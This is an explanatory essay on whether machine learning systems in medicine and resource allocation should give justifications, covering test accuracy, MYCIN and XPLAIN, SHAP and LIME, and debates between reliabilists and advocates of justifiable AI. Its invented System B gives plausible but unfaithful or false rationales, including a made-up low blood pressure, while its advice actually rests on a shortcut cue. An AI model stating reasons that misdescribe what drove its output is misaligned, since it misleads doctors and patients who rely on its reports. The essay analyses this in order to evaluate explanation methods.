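# Evaluating whether machine learning systems give justifications for their decisions

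## What it means for a machine learning system to justify a decision

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples, instead of having a programmer write it. A training procedure finds the rule, usually a large set of numbers, by fitting it to past cases with known answers. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to estimate risks. Some systems also give reasons for their answers, and the people who decide whether a system is fit for use disagree about how much those reasons should count.

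### Training, testing and approval

A project in the mid-1990s set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses one of the project's datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, with 46 features for each, such as age, breathing rate, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86 per cent) died.

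The researchers trained their models on 9,847 of these patients and held back the other 4,352. During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the model's predictions with what happened to the patients and adjusts the model to reduce the error. A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training cases, so the researchers test it on the held-back patients. Test-set accuracy is the share of those patients for whom the model's output is correct.

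When one outcome is rare, researchers often use a related measure instead of accuracy. A program that predicted survival for every pneumonia patient would be right about 89 per cent of the time but useless. Caruana and colleagues therefore reported the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Logistic regression, a simple standard method, scored 0.843, and their best model scored 0.857.

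Figures of this kind became the usual measure partly because they require no knowledge of how a model works, so the same test can rank a neural network, a short list of rules and a doctor. A computer can also calculate the score in moments once the correct answers exist. Other researchers can repeat the comparison years later, as Caruana's group did by keeping the earlier study's split between training and test patients.

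A test score alone does not establish deployment readiness, which means that a system is fit for real use for a stated purpose. A hospital, company or regulator has to make that judgement, and it may first ask for validation through measurements on new data or a trial. Validation also does not examine the system's reasons. Hatton, Atkin and colleagues (2026), in *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia*, warn against confusing accurate prediction with clinical effectiveness and safety, and they want every model that influences treatment to be evaluated in practice. The 1990s project shows that a good score may not be enough for deployment. Its neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients because a more readable model had counted asthma as a sign of lower risk, and nobody could tell what similar patterns the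 networks contained.

### Explanation and justification

The researchers in that project could not explain how the networks reached their predictions. They could also have asked a separate question, whether medical knowledge supported a given prediction. Miller (2017) draws this distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, where a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made.

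Researchers use the words "explanation" and "justification" in different ways. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, treats explanation as part of justification, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes that AI researchers have not agreed on a definition of either word. Miller separates the two: an explanation is an account of how the system came to its output, and a justification gives reasons why the output is correct by the standards of its field. His distinction is more useful for judging machines because a system can do well at one and badly at the other.

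Philosophers similarly distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody in fact acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might bring in the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, but the policy and the case for it would be just as good.

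Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give an example of an intelligible motive that fails to justify an action. John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease, and he donates blood because the donation service will test it and tell him the result. This explains why he donated, but he knew that his own doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk. The philosopher Derek Parfit points out that a person can have a motivating reason without a normative one, or the reverse. Someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief has a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If the canal is frozen and the jumper has not noticed, there is a normative reason not to jump, but it does not motivate the jumper.

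Some philosophers add explanatory reasons as a separate kind. In an example from *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), John punches Peter for betraying him. The betrayal is John's motivating reason. The fact that John knows about the betrayal is an explanatory reason, because it helps explain the punch. The distinction matters for machines because a computer program presumably has no motives. Its counterpart to a motivating reason is the parts of the input, and the computations on them, that caused the output.

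### Expert systems and the demand for justification

People have demanded that programs justify their advice since the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as handwritten if-then rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, from Stanford University, which advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked up the rules that could establish its identity. If a rule needed a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal, which the program pursued by trying further rules or asking the doctor. It recorded these steps in a tree of goals, noting which rules had succeeded and why the others had failed.

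*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could use the tree to question the program. If MYCIN asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed the purpose of the question, which was to find the organism's category. It also printed the conditions it had already established (the organism's staining, shape and tolerance of oxygen), the condition still open, and the rule that connected them. Under that rule, if the established conditions held and the infection came from outside the hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, for a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moved up the tree to the larger goal of identifying the organism. Typing HOW moved down the tree to show how the program had established a condition. It cited another rule for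 the tolerance of oxygen, and for the staining it printed "You said so" with the number of the doctor's earlier answer.

Answers like these could hardly misdescribe how the program worked, since they were translations of the rules it had just run, but they did not explain why the rules were correct. William Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, ran into this limit when he tried to use MYCIN to teach medical students. One rule barred the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth. MYCIN did not contain this fact, so it could cite the rule but not justify it. Clancey also found that doctors who believed and followed a rule often could not tell him why it was correct, or slowly and tentatively offered a reason that did not sound like the one they had been using.

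William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the same gap in a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is close to its useful one. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it proposed temporarily reducing the dose. The program could report its steps, such as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high, but not why high calcium calls for less of the drug. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout attributed this to how people write software. The programmer needs the medical reason to write the instruction, but the program can run the instruction without it, as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

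His remedy was XPLAIN, a system in which a second program wrote the digitalis adviser. That program combined medical facts, such as that low potassium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, with principles of treatment, such as that a patient should get less of a drug when some finding makes its harmful effects worse. XPLAIN recorded how it combined the two at every step and built its answers from the record. When a doctor asked why the new adviser needed the potassium level, the answer was that low potassium and digitalis both make the same dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so a patient with low potassium should get a smaller dose.

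Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, states a general requirement that a program giving medical advice be able to show that its actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain", as a doctor would expect of a human consultant. Swartout supports this requirement mainly through the comparison with a consultant. He did not formally analyse the 1979 recordings, which show that users ask for justifications but not that they make worse decisions without them.

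### The forms that stated reasons take

XPLAIN could recover the medical reasons because people had written them into the system. Training adjusts numbers to fit the data without recording any reasons, so developers of trained systems have to get stated reasons in some other way. A stated reason here means anything a system produces in support of its output.

One approach is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. LIME, for example, starts with a single case, such as that of Steve, whose loan application a model has refused. It feeds the model many slightly altered versions of his application, then fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights, such as those for income and debt, serve as the explanation. Babic and colleagues object that the formula holds only for applications similar to Steve's. Another applicant would get different weights from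 the same model, because a straight line can approximate a curve near one point but not along its whole length.

SHAP, another widely used method, borrows from game theory a way of sharing out a joint result. The share of feature i among n features, its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every order in which the features could arrive, S is the set that arrived before i, and v is the result with only the features in the brackets present. Babic and colleagues illustrate the idea with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, she pays 10 dollars and Bob's joining adds 10. If Bob books first, he pays 15 and Alice adds 5. Alice's share is the average of 10 and 5, or 7.50 dollars, and Bob's is 12.50. The 46 features of a pneumonia patient can arrive in more than 10⁵⁷ orders, so in practice SHAP has to approximate.

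Babic and colleagues regard both methods as after-the-fact rationalisations that give neither the true cause of an output nor a good reason for it. That seems too harsh for some purposes. If the approximation is close, an attribution can show a developer that a model relies heavily on the name of the hospital. But it can't explain why fast breathing, for example, is a reason to admit a patient. It gives only a numerical weight, so the reader has to supply the medical principle.

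Language models, which are trained to continue text, can state the principle in words. A written rationale may cite the findings, the guideline and the conclusion, which is close to what Swartout asked for, and a doctor can check every claim in it. But the model generates a rationale the same way it generates any other text, often after it has given the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the rationale describes what led to the answer.

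A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. These steps become part of the input from which the model computes the answer, so they can affect it. A reader can also look for the step where an argument goes wrong. But the model also does a lot of computation that never appears as text, so the written steps may do little to determine the answer.

In mathematics, a system can write its reasons as a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a proof checker can then verify each step mechanically. A proof that passes establishes its theorem no matter how the system found it, which makes this the strongest kind of justification available. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question. The method also needs exact definitions and axioms, which don't exist for decisions such as whether a patient needs a hospital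 bed.

### Sound, faithful and plausible reasons

Stated reasons are sound when their premises are true and support the output. Judging this takes knowledge of the field, so researchers use expert graders or automatic graders, which are language models. Stated reasons are faithful when they match what actually produced the output. Researchers test this, for example, by changing an input and checking whether the output changes with it. Reasons are plausible when they convince a reader, whether or not they are sound or faithful.

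These properties can occur separately, as an invented example shows. A woman of 78 arrives at hospital with pneumonia. She is newly confused, breathes 32 times a minute, and has a blood urea of 11 mmol/L and a blood pressure of 118/70. British guidelines recommend the CURB-65 score, whose components Hatton and colleagues list. It gives one point each for new confusion, urea above 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure (below 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic) and an age of 65 or over. She scores four out of five, and admission is the right advice.

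Suppose two systems give the same advice about a patient. System A bases its advice on her age, confusion, breathing and urea. System B relies on a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers on test cases without the evidence the task is about. Here the cue is a note in her record that her chest X-ray came from a portable machine, which staff at this hospital take to patients too ill to be moved.

System A gives a rationale that is both sound and faithful:

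> Admit. The patient is 78 and newly confused, with a breathing rate of 32 and a urea level of 11 mmol/L. Her CURB-65 score of 4 indicates a high risk of death within 30 days.

System B might print the same words. The justification would be just as sound but unfaithful, because the advice came from the note about the machine. Nobody could detect this difference by reading the justification.

A faithful rationale from System B would be unsound:

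> Admit. The chest X-ray came from a portable machine.

The premise is true, but the choice of machine is not a medical reason to admit someone to the hospital. If the hospital began using portable machines for everyone, System B would start recommending admission for people who could safely go home.

System B could also produce a rationale that is neither sound nor faithful:

> Admit. The patient's blood pressure is 82/50, which is a sign of severe pneumonia.

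Her blood pressure is 118/70, which is not low, and it did not affect the advice. The rationale is still plausible because low blood pressure is one of the CURB-65 criteria, and a hurried doctor who did not open the chart would probably accept it. The same doctor would find the remark about the X-ray machine absurd, although it is the only one of System B's rationales that would reveal the fault.

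A sound rationale can still be incomplete. Philosophers hold that a normative reason can favour an action and still be outweighed by a stronger reason against it, and the same is true of decisions about pneumonia. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells hospital doctors to use CURB-65 together with clinical judgement. In *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to hospital)* (2025), NICE also asks them to weigh the patient's preferences, any advance care plan and the safety of the home when care at home is an option. A rationale that cites only the score may therefore be sound but omit the fact that should have decided the case.

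There are four views on what someone must show before a hospital uses a system of this kind. The first requires only high accuracy on held-back cases, supported by validation, so System B may pass for as long as its shortcut keeps working. The second also requires the system to give sound reasons, even if those reasons did not produce its advice. The third is stricter and requires the reasons to be faithful, which rules out System B however well written its reasons are. The fourth puts the burden on the people responsible, the hospital and its doctors, who must be able to explain to the woman or her family why she is being kept in.

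## The view that tested accuracy is enough

People who hold this view would let a hospital use a system without asking for its reasons, as long as careful tests show that it works. They write mainly about medicine, and most want more evidence than a good score on held-back cases. They want what regulators demand for a new drug, including trials on patients. Once that evidence exists, they argue, a rationale adds little, and a hospital that rejects the more accurate system because nobody can explain its outputs will harm its patients.

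### London's argument from medical practice

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) credits the philosopher Alex John London with first stating this position for medical machine learning, in 2019. London begins with why people expect experts to justify their advice. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a beam of a certain depth, because engineers know the loads, the materials and the equations that connect them. Swartout's demand for justification assumes that doctors have the same kind of knowledge.

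London replies that doctors often treat patients without knowing why the treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have given patients lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on patients getting better. A doctor's own judgement can be just as opaque. When doctors adjust a treatment to a patient's age and other illnesses, they go beyond what trials have tested and draw on associations from experience, which they may be unable to explain. Clancey had met the same difficulty when he asked doctors why MYCIN's rules were correct.

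Medicine also has a record of convincing theories that turned out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Oncologists also had a plausible theory for treating advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow, but the treatment harmed patients and used up scarce resources. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They had more cancer and more deaths than the control group, and the trial ended early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, although their developers had a theory of why they should work.

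London concludes that where causal knowledge is this patchy, careful testing deserves more weight than reasons. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because people can understand how it works will miss more diseases and send more healthy people for unnecessary tests. He would have regulators approve a system only for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would test the system on data from several places, look for conditions in which it fails, and compare it with existing care in a trial that measures what happens to patients. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy after installing it.

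The mastectomy and chemotherapy cases support only part of this conclusion. They show how dangerous it is to rely on a theory instead of a trial, as those doctors did. But the stricter views require reasons in addition to tests, and the histories of aspirin and mastectomy don't show that reasons are worthless once a trial is complete. London's case against the stricter views therefore depends on whether requiring reasons makes systems less accurate.

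Grote objects to the comparison with drugs. Doctors can often assume that a drug that worked in a trial will work at other hospitals if the trial included patients like theirs. But a model may be less accurate even at another hospital in the same city, because staff there may label records differently or use different cameras. Grote cites a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade. London's call for tests in several places answers part of this objection, but a hospital cannot run a new trial every time it changes its equipment, so it would help to know in advance which cues a model depends on.

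### Computational reliabilism

Other philosophers draw on the theory of knowledge to defend the view. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe that process. A person with good eyesight can know that there is a cup on the table without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Formanek (2019) applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, and Durán (2025) extends it to machine learning across the sciences in *Beyond transparency*.

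Durán and Jongsma first argue that explanations cannot provide the trust people want from them. Suppose a hospital has an opaque system, A, for classifying skin cancers, and a second program, P, describes how A uses the size, shape and colour of a mole. The description is appealing, but the doctor needs a reason to believe it is correct. P may have left out variables that matter, or grouped cases misleadingly. To settle this, someone would have to explain P, and the same problem would arise for that explanation. Durán and Jongsma therefore look for evidence about A from outside the system.

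Their example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff may trust its next dose if dose-AI is a reliable system, and the formal definition compares two ways in which a run of good results could have come about:

P(next results are trustworthy | a reliable system produced the earlier ones) > P(next results are trustworthy | an unreliable process produced the earlier ones by luck)

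The bar means "given that". A run of correct doses is poor evidence if it was luck, so staff need some way to rule luck out. Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence from the work on simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it
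- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts in the field

Computational reliabilism requires much more than a test score. System B, which recommended hospital admission because a portable machine had taken the patient's X-ray, could do well on held-back cases. But it should fail a robustness analysis that tests whether deleting the note about the machine changes the advice. Durán and Jongsma propose transparency as another kind of evidence. At one point they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

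Grote finds the account promising but too vague. The inequality only ranks a reliable system above an unreliable one, so if the old system gave the right dose 50 times in 100, a new one that gave it 55 times might qualify. Durán and Jongsma also don't state how much of each kind of evidence a medical system needs, or how to measure it. A hospital could not use their account to reject a system until someone had set those thresholds.

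Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable system justifies a doctor in believing its output, but that the doctor and the patient still have to work out what to do about it. They describe a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the predicted risk is raised, some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can trust the prediction completely and still disagree about the treatment. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this argument compelling but think the gap between justified belief and justified action is still a reason for fear.

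### Justification and fairness without explanations

Another philosopher, Maya Krishnan, questions whether opaque systems pose a general problem. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical feature makes a system interpretable. She adds that people usually want interpretability for the sake of another goal, such as justification or avoiding discrimination. If so, they should pursue that goal directly, and explaining the algorithm is only one possible way to reach it.

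Testing can detect discrimination without any account of how a system computes its decisions. A hospital that worries about how a triage system treats women can compare how many heart attacks the system misses in women and in men. A large difference would reveal the problem. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and others used a similar comparison to find racial bias in an opaque algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. But this method finds only unfairness that somebody thought to measure, in groups that the records identify, so it can miss shortcuts that nobody suspects.

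The same reasoning leads several medical writers to ask for trials instead of explanations. In a 2021 article that Grote discusses, Boris Babic and three co-authors advised health professionals to be wary of after-the-fact explanations and to focus on whether a system is safe and effective. They also doubted that such explanations help to hold anyone accountable, because a medical device may combine several opaque components and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and his co-authors accepted readable models in some cases, such as predicting kidney failure in order to allocate scarce dialysis. Marzyeh Ghassemi and others, also in 2021, called for thorough validation across many different populations. *OASIS +*, which presents a model for predicting deaths in intensive care,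 proposes a test borrowed from drug research. Researchers would randomly decide which patients' doctors see the model's results, and if those patients did better, hospitals should adopt the model even if it is a black box.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare*, published online by the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in October 2025, argues that explanations can do harm because doctors tend to read them as statements about causes. Doctors may then trust a model because its explanation agrees with what they already believed, or dismiss a good model because its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge. The article proposes basing trust on validation and on studies of how a model affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

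Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show how this can happen using simulated patients. They wrote the causal rules themselves, so they knew the true causes of disease. Under these rules, smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Old age and diabetes also cause kidney disease. Diabetes leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, giving it smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin but not diabetes. On 100,000 new patients, the model scored 0.80 on the ranking measure that Caruana's group used, and its estimated risks matched the actual frequencies well.

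They then applied SHAP, the method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Insulin ranked as the most important input because the model had no diabetes variable and insulin use served as a proxy for it. Smoking ranked last because blood pressure already carried most of the same information. Greater age lowered the predicted risk, the reverse of its true effect, because every patient was in hospital, where older people often arrive for reasons unrelated to their kidneys. All three findings correctly described the data. But a doctor who read them as causes might stop a patient's insulin, and one who rejected the model because of the age result would lose a tool that works for hospital patients. Carriero and colleagues stress that a fully readable model trained on the same data would have the same problem.

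*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that explanations can be useful without reproducing a system's exact reasoning. It argues that even imperfect explanations can give doctors a working understanding of a system, improve the combined accuracy of doctors and system, and help doctors justify their decisions. A trial could test the effect on accuracy by giving explanations to only some of the doctors.

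The position is harder to apply than it sounds, because accuracy in a validation study, even on new patients, does not guarantee benefit. *From algorithms to action* (2024) warns that many models in cancer research could cause harm when doctors use them to choose treatments, even though they were accurate in validation studies. Suppose a model correctly predicts early death for patients with a certain tumour, and doctors respond by withholding a treatment that would have prolonged their lives. The patients die early, and the model looks as accurate as before. Only a study that compares outcomes with and without the model would reveal the harm.

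Researchers also rarely gather the evidence that this view requires. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) reviewed machine learning studies in leading medical informatics journals and found that fewer than 4 per cent tested their models on data from another institution, region or period. A hospital that followed London's advice would therefore have to reject most published models or pay for the tests itself.

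### The asthma patients

Critics of this view often cite the pneumonia project, in which a readable model counted asthma as a sign of lower risk. Virgolin and Cinà explain in *Black box AI Models* that hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where the extra attention meant that fewer of them died. The models therefore learned to associate asthma with survival. A hospital that used such a model to choose outpatients might have sent patients with asthma home, even though such patients had survived because of intensive treatment. Testing the model on held-back patients could not expose this danger, because those patients had received the same care. When Caruana's group found the pattern in its own model in 2015, it could change the model so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

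London replies that the critics have misdescribed the fault. They assume that the model should estimate how likely a patient is to die before any treatment, so that a hospital can direct care to those who need it most. The data could not support that estimate for any patient, because every patient had received some treatment, and patients with different histories had received different amounts. Correcting the figure for asthma leaves the other distortions in place. London adds that with detailed treatment records, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous for a pneumonia patient who does not go to intensive care.

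He also points out that the model was correct about a different question, namely who is most likely to die under standard care. Patients with asthma really are at lower risk under that care, because it includes sending them to intensive care. A hospital could use that prediction to find groups who need more care than they now get. But a model of this kind is not suited to working out how to improve a group's chances, which is a separate question about causes. London proposes deciding what question the data can be used to answer, testing the model on exactly that question, and forbidding other uses.

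London even uses the example to argue against readable models. People who can see the associations inside a model may mistake them for causes and start using the model for tasks it hasn't been tested on. Carriero's insulin example shows how easily that could happen.

This reply correctly identifies what was wrong with the data, but it doesn't explain how the researchers would have found out. The project was meant to choose outpatients, and nobody had noticed that the data were unsuitable for that. A trial might have revealed the problem, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home with pneumonia. Somebody found it without putting anyone at risk, by reading a list of rules. Virgolin and Cinà similarly argue that companies have good reason to look for faults before late-stage trials of new treatments, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies can still run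 the trials afterwards. Virgolin and Cinà want experts to use explanations to check a model against established medical knowledge, never to learn new facts about disease from it.

The asthma case is therefore good evidence for examining a model before a trial, but weaker evidence for requiring a reason with every decision. The researchers needed to see the asthma rule once, and they could interpret it only because somebody knew how hospitals treated asthma patients.

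### Whether reasons cost accuracy

London's warning about missed diseases assumes that hospitals must often choose between an accurate system and one that can give reasons. Whether they face that choice depends partly on where the reasons come from. SHAP and LIME analyse a finished model and leave its outputs unchanged, so they cannot make it less accurate. A hospital could lose accuracy by replacing an opaque model with a readable one, or by training a model to produce reasons as part of its answer.

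The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects London's assumption about readable models. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) calls it a myth that there is "necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". The pneumonia data support her view, since the best score that Caruana's group reported came from a model in which a doctor could inspect every component as a graph. One such result is enough to show that the trade-off is not necessary, but it cannot show that a good readable model exists for every task.

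Images seem to be harder for simple models. Grote notes that nearly all the recent breakthroughs in medical machine learning came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and he doubts that very simple models can match its results. He sees more promise in networks with some readable parts, such as one for breast X-rays that compares new images with earlier cases as a radiologist might. The Next Web (2020), reporting on Rudin's work, observed that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability depends on the field and the kind of data. A doctor can interpret each measurement in a pneumonia record on its own, but not an individual pixel in a scan.

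In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) found a large loss of accuracy in language models that write out their reasons, and a way to avoid it. They used the health histories of 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 had later developed Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. The models had to predict from a person's earlier history whether a diagnosis would follow within five years. The histories were sparse, averaging about 18 of 1,167 possible entries.

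The researchers trained two small open models on these histories. They trained some versions to write only the answer and others to write a rationale before the answer. The example rationales used in training came from a language model that was given both the patient's history and the correct answer. Across 504 combinations of settings, the answer-only versions averaged 0.734 on the ranking measure. The versions that wrote a rationale first averaged 0.604 with free-text rationales and 0.592 with rationales written as a series of steps.

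On 853 test patients, the best rationale-first version raised 86 false alarms, compared with 26 for the best answer-only version. It also missed 112 of the people who developed dementia, compared with 98. Poor example rationales do not seem to be the cause, because a clinical expert who graded a sample of them rated them highly for medical accuracy and for keeping to the patient's record. The problem seems to be that a medically correct rationale can still be a poor guide to who will fall ill. It may include smoking, high body weight and weak results on a cognitive test, which are real risk factors that many people without dementia also have.

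Su and colleagues then kept the same free-text rationales but placed them after the answer. In this smaller experiment, with fixed settings, the models scored as follows:

| What the model learned to write | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then answer | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Answer, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

The researchers suggest that the order matters because the writer of the example rationales already knew the answers and was explaining them. A model that writes its rationale first has no answer to explain yet, and any mistake in the rationale then affects its prediction. Rationales also helped without training. Adding five worked examples with rationales to the models' instructions raised the average score from 0.552 to 0.648.

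These results come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers ran the full experiment on only one disease. A single run on heart disease and stroke showed a smaller loss, from 0.669 to 0.632. The study therefore cannot establish that reasoning before answering makes language models worse in general. It does show that training a model on rationales an expert approves of can worsen its predictions, so London's worry about accuracy applies to this way of producing reasons. In the version that avoided the loss, the model gave its answer before it wrote the rationale, so the rationale could not have influenced the prediction it accompanied.

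## The view that a system should give good reasons, even if they did not produce the decision

Some philosophers of medicine think that a sound rationale is valuable even if it had no influence on the decision. They want systems to be accurate, but they also want the people a decision affects to be able to see why it is correct. A system has what they call algorithmic justifiability if it can help its users understand why its decisions are correct, whether or not anyone knows how it reached them.

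### What a patient needs to know

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, introduce the idea with an imaginary patient, Alice, who has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to survive until her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her doctor, Bob, would choose chemotherapy, but an opaque system recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. The system is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Studies have shown its recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors' judgement alone. Bob therefore recommends palliative care, but he can't tell Alice why it is better for her.

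Alice cannot tell whether this advice suits her. The system may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause her severe pain, or that she would die before the birth even with treatment. She might accept either reason. But it may instead have given more weight to avoiding moderate discomfort than to a few extra months of life, and she would disagree with that. The system's record of accuracy is compatible with all three possibilities. Bob would take the decision away from her if he always followed the system, but the system would be useless if he always ignored it.

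A reliabilist could reply that the record already justifies Alice in believing the advice is good. Muralidharan and colleagues answer with the example of a doctor who tells a patient, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years", and picks the treatment that suits her best. The patient has good grounds to believe him, but he has still made her decision for her. Two of the three philosophers later added the example of a parole hearing. A psychiatrist may be extremely reliable at predicting who will reoffend, but a prisoner denied parole will still want to know why he is considered dangerous.

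Both examples involve someone with a stake in the decision, and in Alice's case the right answer depends on her values. The argument is weaker when a system only reports a fact, such as whether a bone is broken. Muralidharan and colleagues think it is still desirable for somebody to understand why such an output is correct, but they do not work out how much this matters.

### Justifiable AI

One proposal is a hypothetical design called Justifiable AI, which has two models. The primary model is opaque and makes the recommendation. A secondary model, trained on medical and ethical writing, then writes one or more arguments for that recommendation. These arguments need not match anything that happened inside the primary model.

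Muralidharan and colleagues point to an existing program that works in a similar way on photographs of birds. One model identifies the species. Another compares a description of the photograph with a description of the species and explains why the bird is, for example, a western grebe. There is no reason to think the first model used the features mentioned in the explanation, but a birdwatcher can check them against the photograph.

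In Alice's case, the secondary model generates the argument that chemotherapy could extend her life by only six months, while moderately reducing her quality of life. Bob confirms that this is medically plausible. Alice replies that six months is what she needs and that she can bear the discomfort, so they reject the recommendation. The argument helps because it contains an explicit assumption about her values, which she can correct.

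In a 2026 version of the case, the argument leads to the opposite result. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give a patient called Dave a few more years, but they would probably cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. Shared meals are central to Dave's culture, and he sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy food. His doctor, Susan, typed this background into her notes but overlooked it when deciding to recommend chemotherapy. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which happens to correlate with his preferences and his susceptibility to side effects.

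Dave would learn from a faithful explanation that his ethnicity influenced the advice. He might then reject the advice and choose a treatment that he would regret. Susan would see from a justification that she had forgotten about the food. The system's accuracy record alone could not have helped her. She had already rechecked her reasoning without finding a mistake, and she could not tell from the record whether her reasoning was faultless and the system was wrong this time, or she had overlooked something and the system was probably right.

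Both examples are weak because the philosophers know the right answer and give the secondary model a helpful argument. In practice, the secondary model would write an argument for whatever the primary model recommended. If the primary model had recommended chemotherapy for Dave, the secondary model might have written that most patients accept mouth ulcers in return for extra years. Susan already believed this, so the argument would have strengthened her mistake.

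The design also depends on users knowing that the reasons they read may not have produced the decision. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) proposes that a language model asked to explain its output should first state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, and could then offer ways to justify or evaluate the output.

### Justifying decisions about scarce resources

Babic, Savulescu and colleagues reach a similar position through an analogy with the law. When an American federal appeals court reviews a trial, it usually examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion. It does not consider whether, for example, a judge who used to be a prosecutor was really moved by sympathy for the police. Babic and colleagues want people to examine a machine's decisions in the same way. They admit that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to an appeal. This exception is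 awkward for their view, because it means the cause of a decision can matter however good the written opinion is.

Their main example is a queue of 100 people waiting for kidneys. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm gives the first fifty places to the white patients. Tom, who is Black, is 57th and asks why. He could not tell from a list of the inputs that affected his position whether it was fair. To justify it, someone would have to compare the patients' need, their chances of a successful transplant and the years of life they could expect to gain, while respecting principles such as never counting race. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place.

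On this account, a justification has to defend how the system distributes benefits and harms, the process behind that distribution, or both, and not just a single output. Babic and colleagues also doubt that a machine should write the justification. Facts about the world cannot settle which moral principle should take priority, and neither can a count of what most people believe, since majorities have supported slavery. Their doubt conflicts with using a secondary model that weighs values by itself, but it is easier to reconcile with Alice's case, where the model only suggests an argument and she decides whether she shares the argument's values.

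Babic and colleagues do not require a justification for every output, since demanding one for each automated trade on a stock exchange would make little sense. Someone refused an organ or medical care may have a right to a justification, and in less serious cases people could apply for one. Requiring a justification forces institutions to commit to a reason that others can challenge, and shows respect for the person who loses out.

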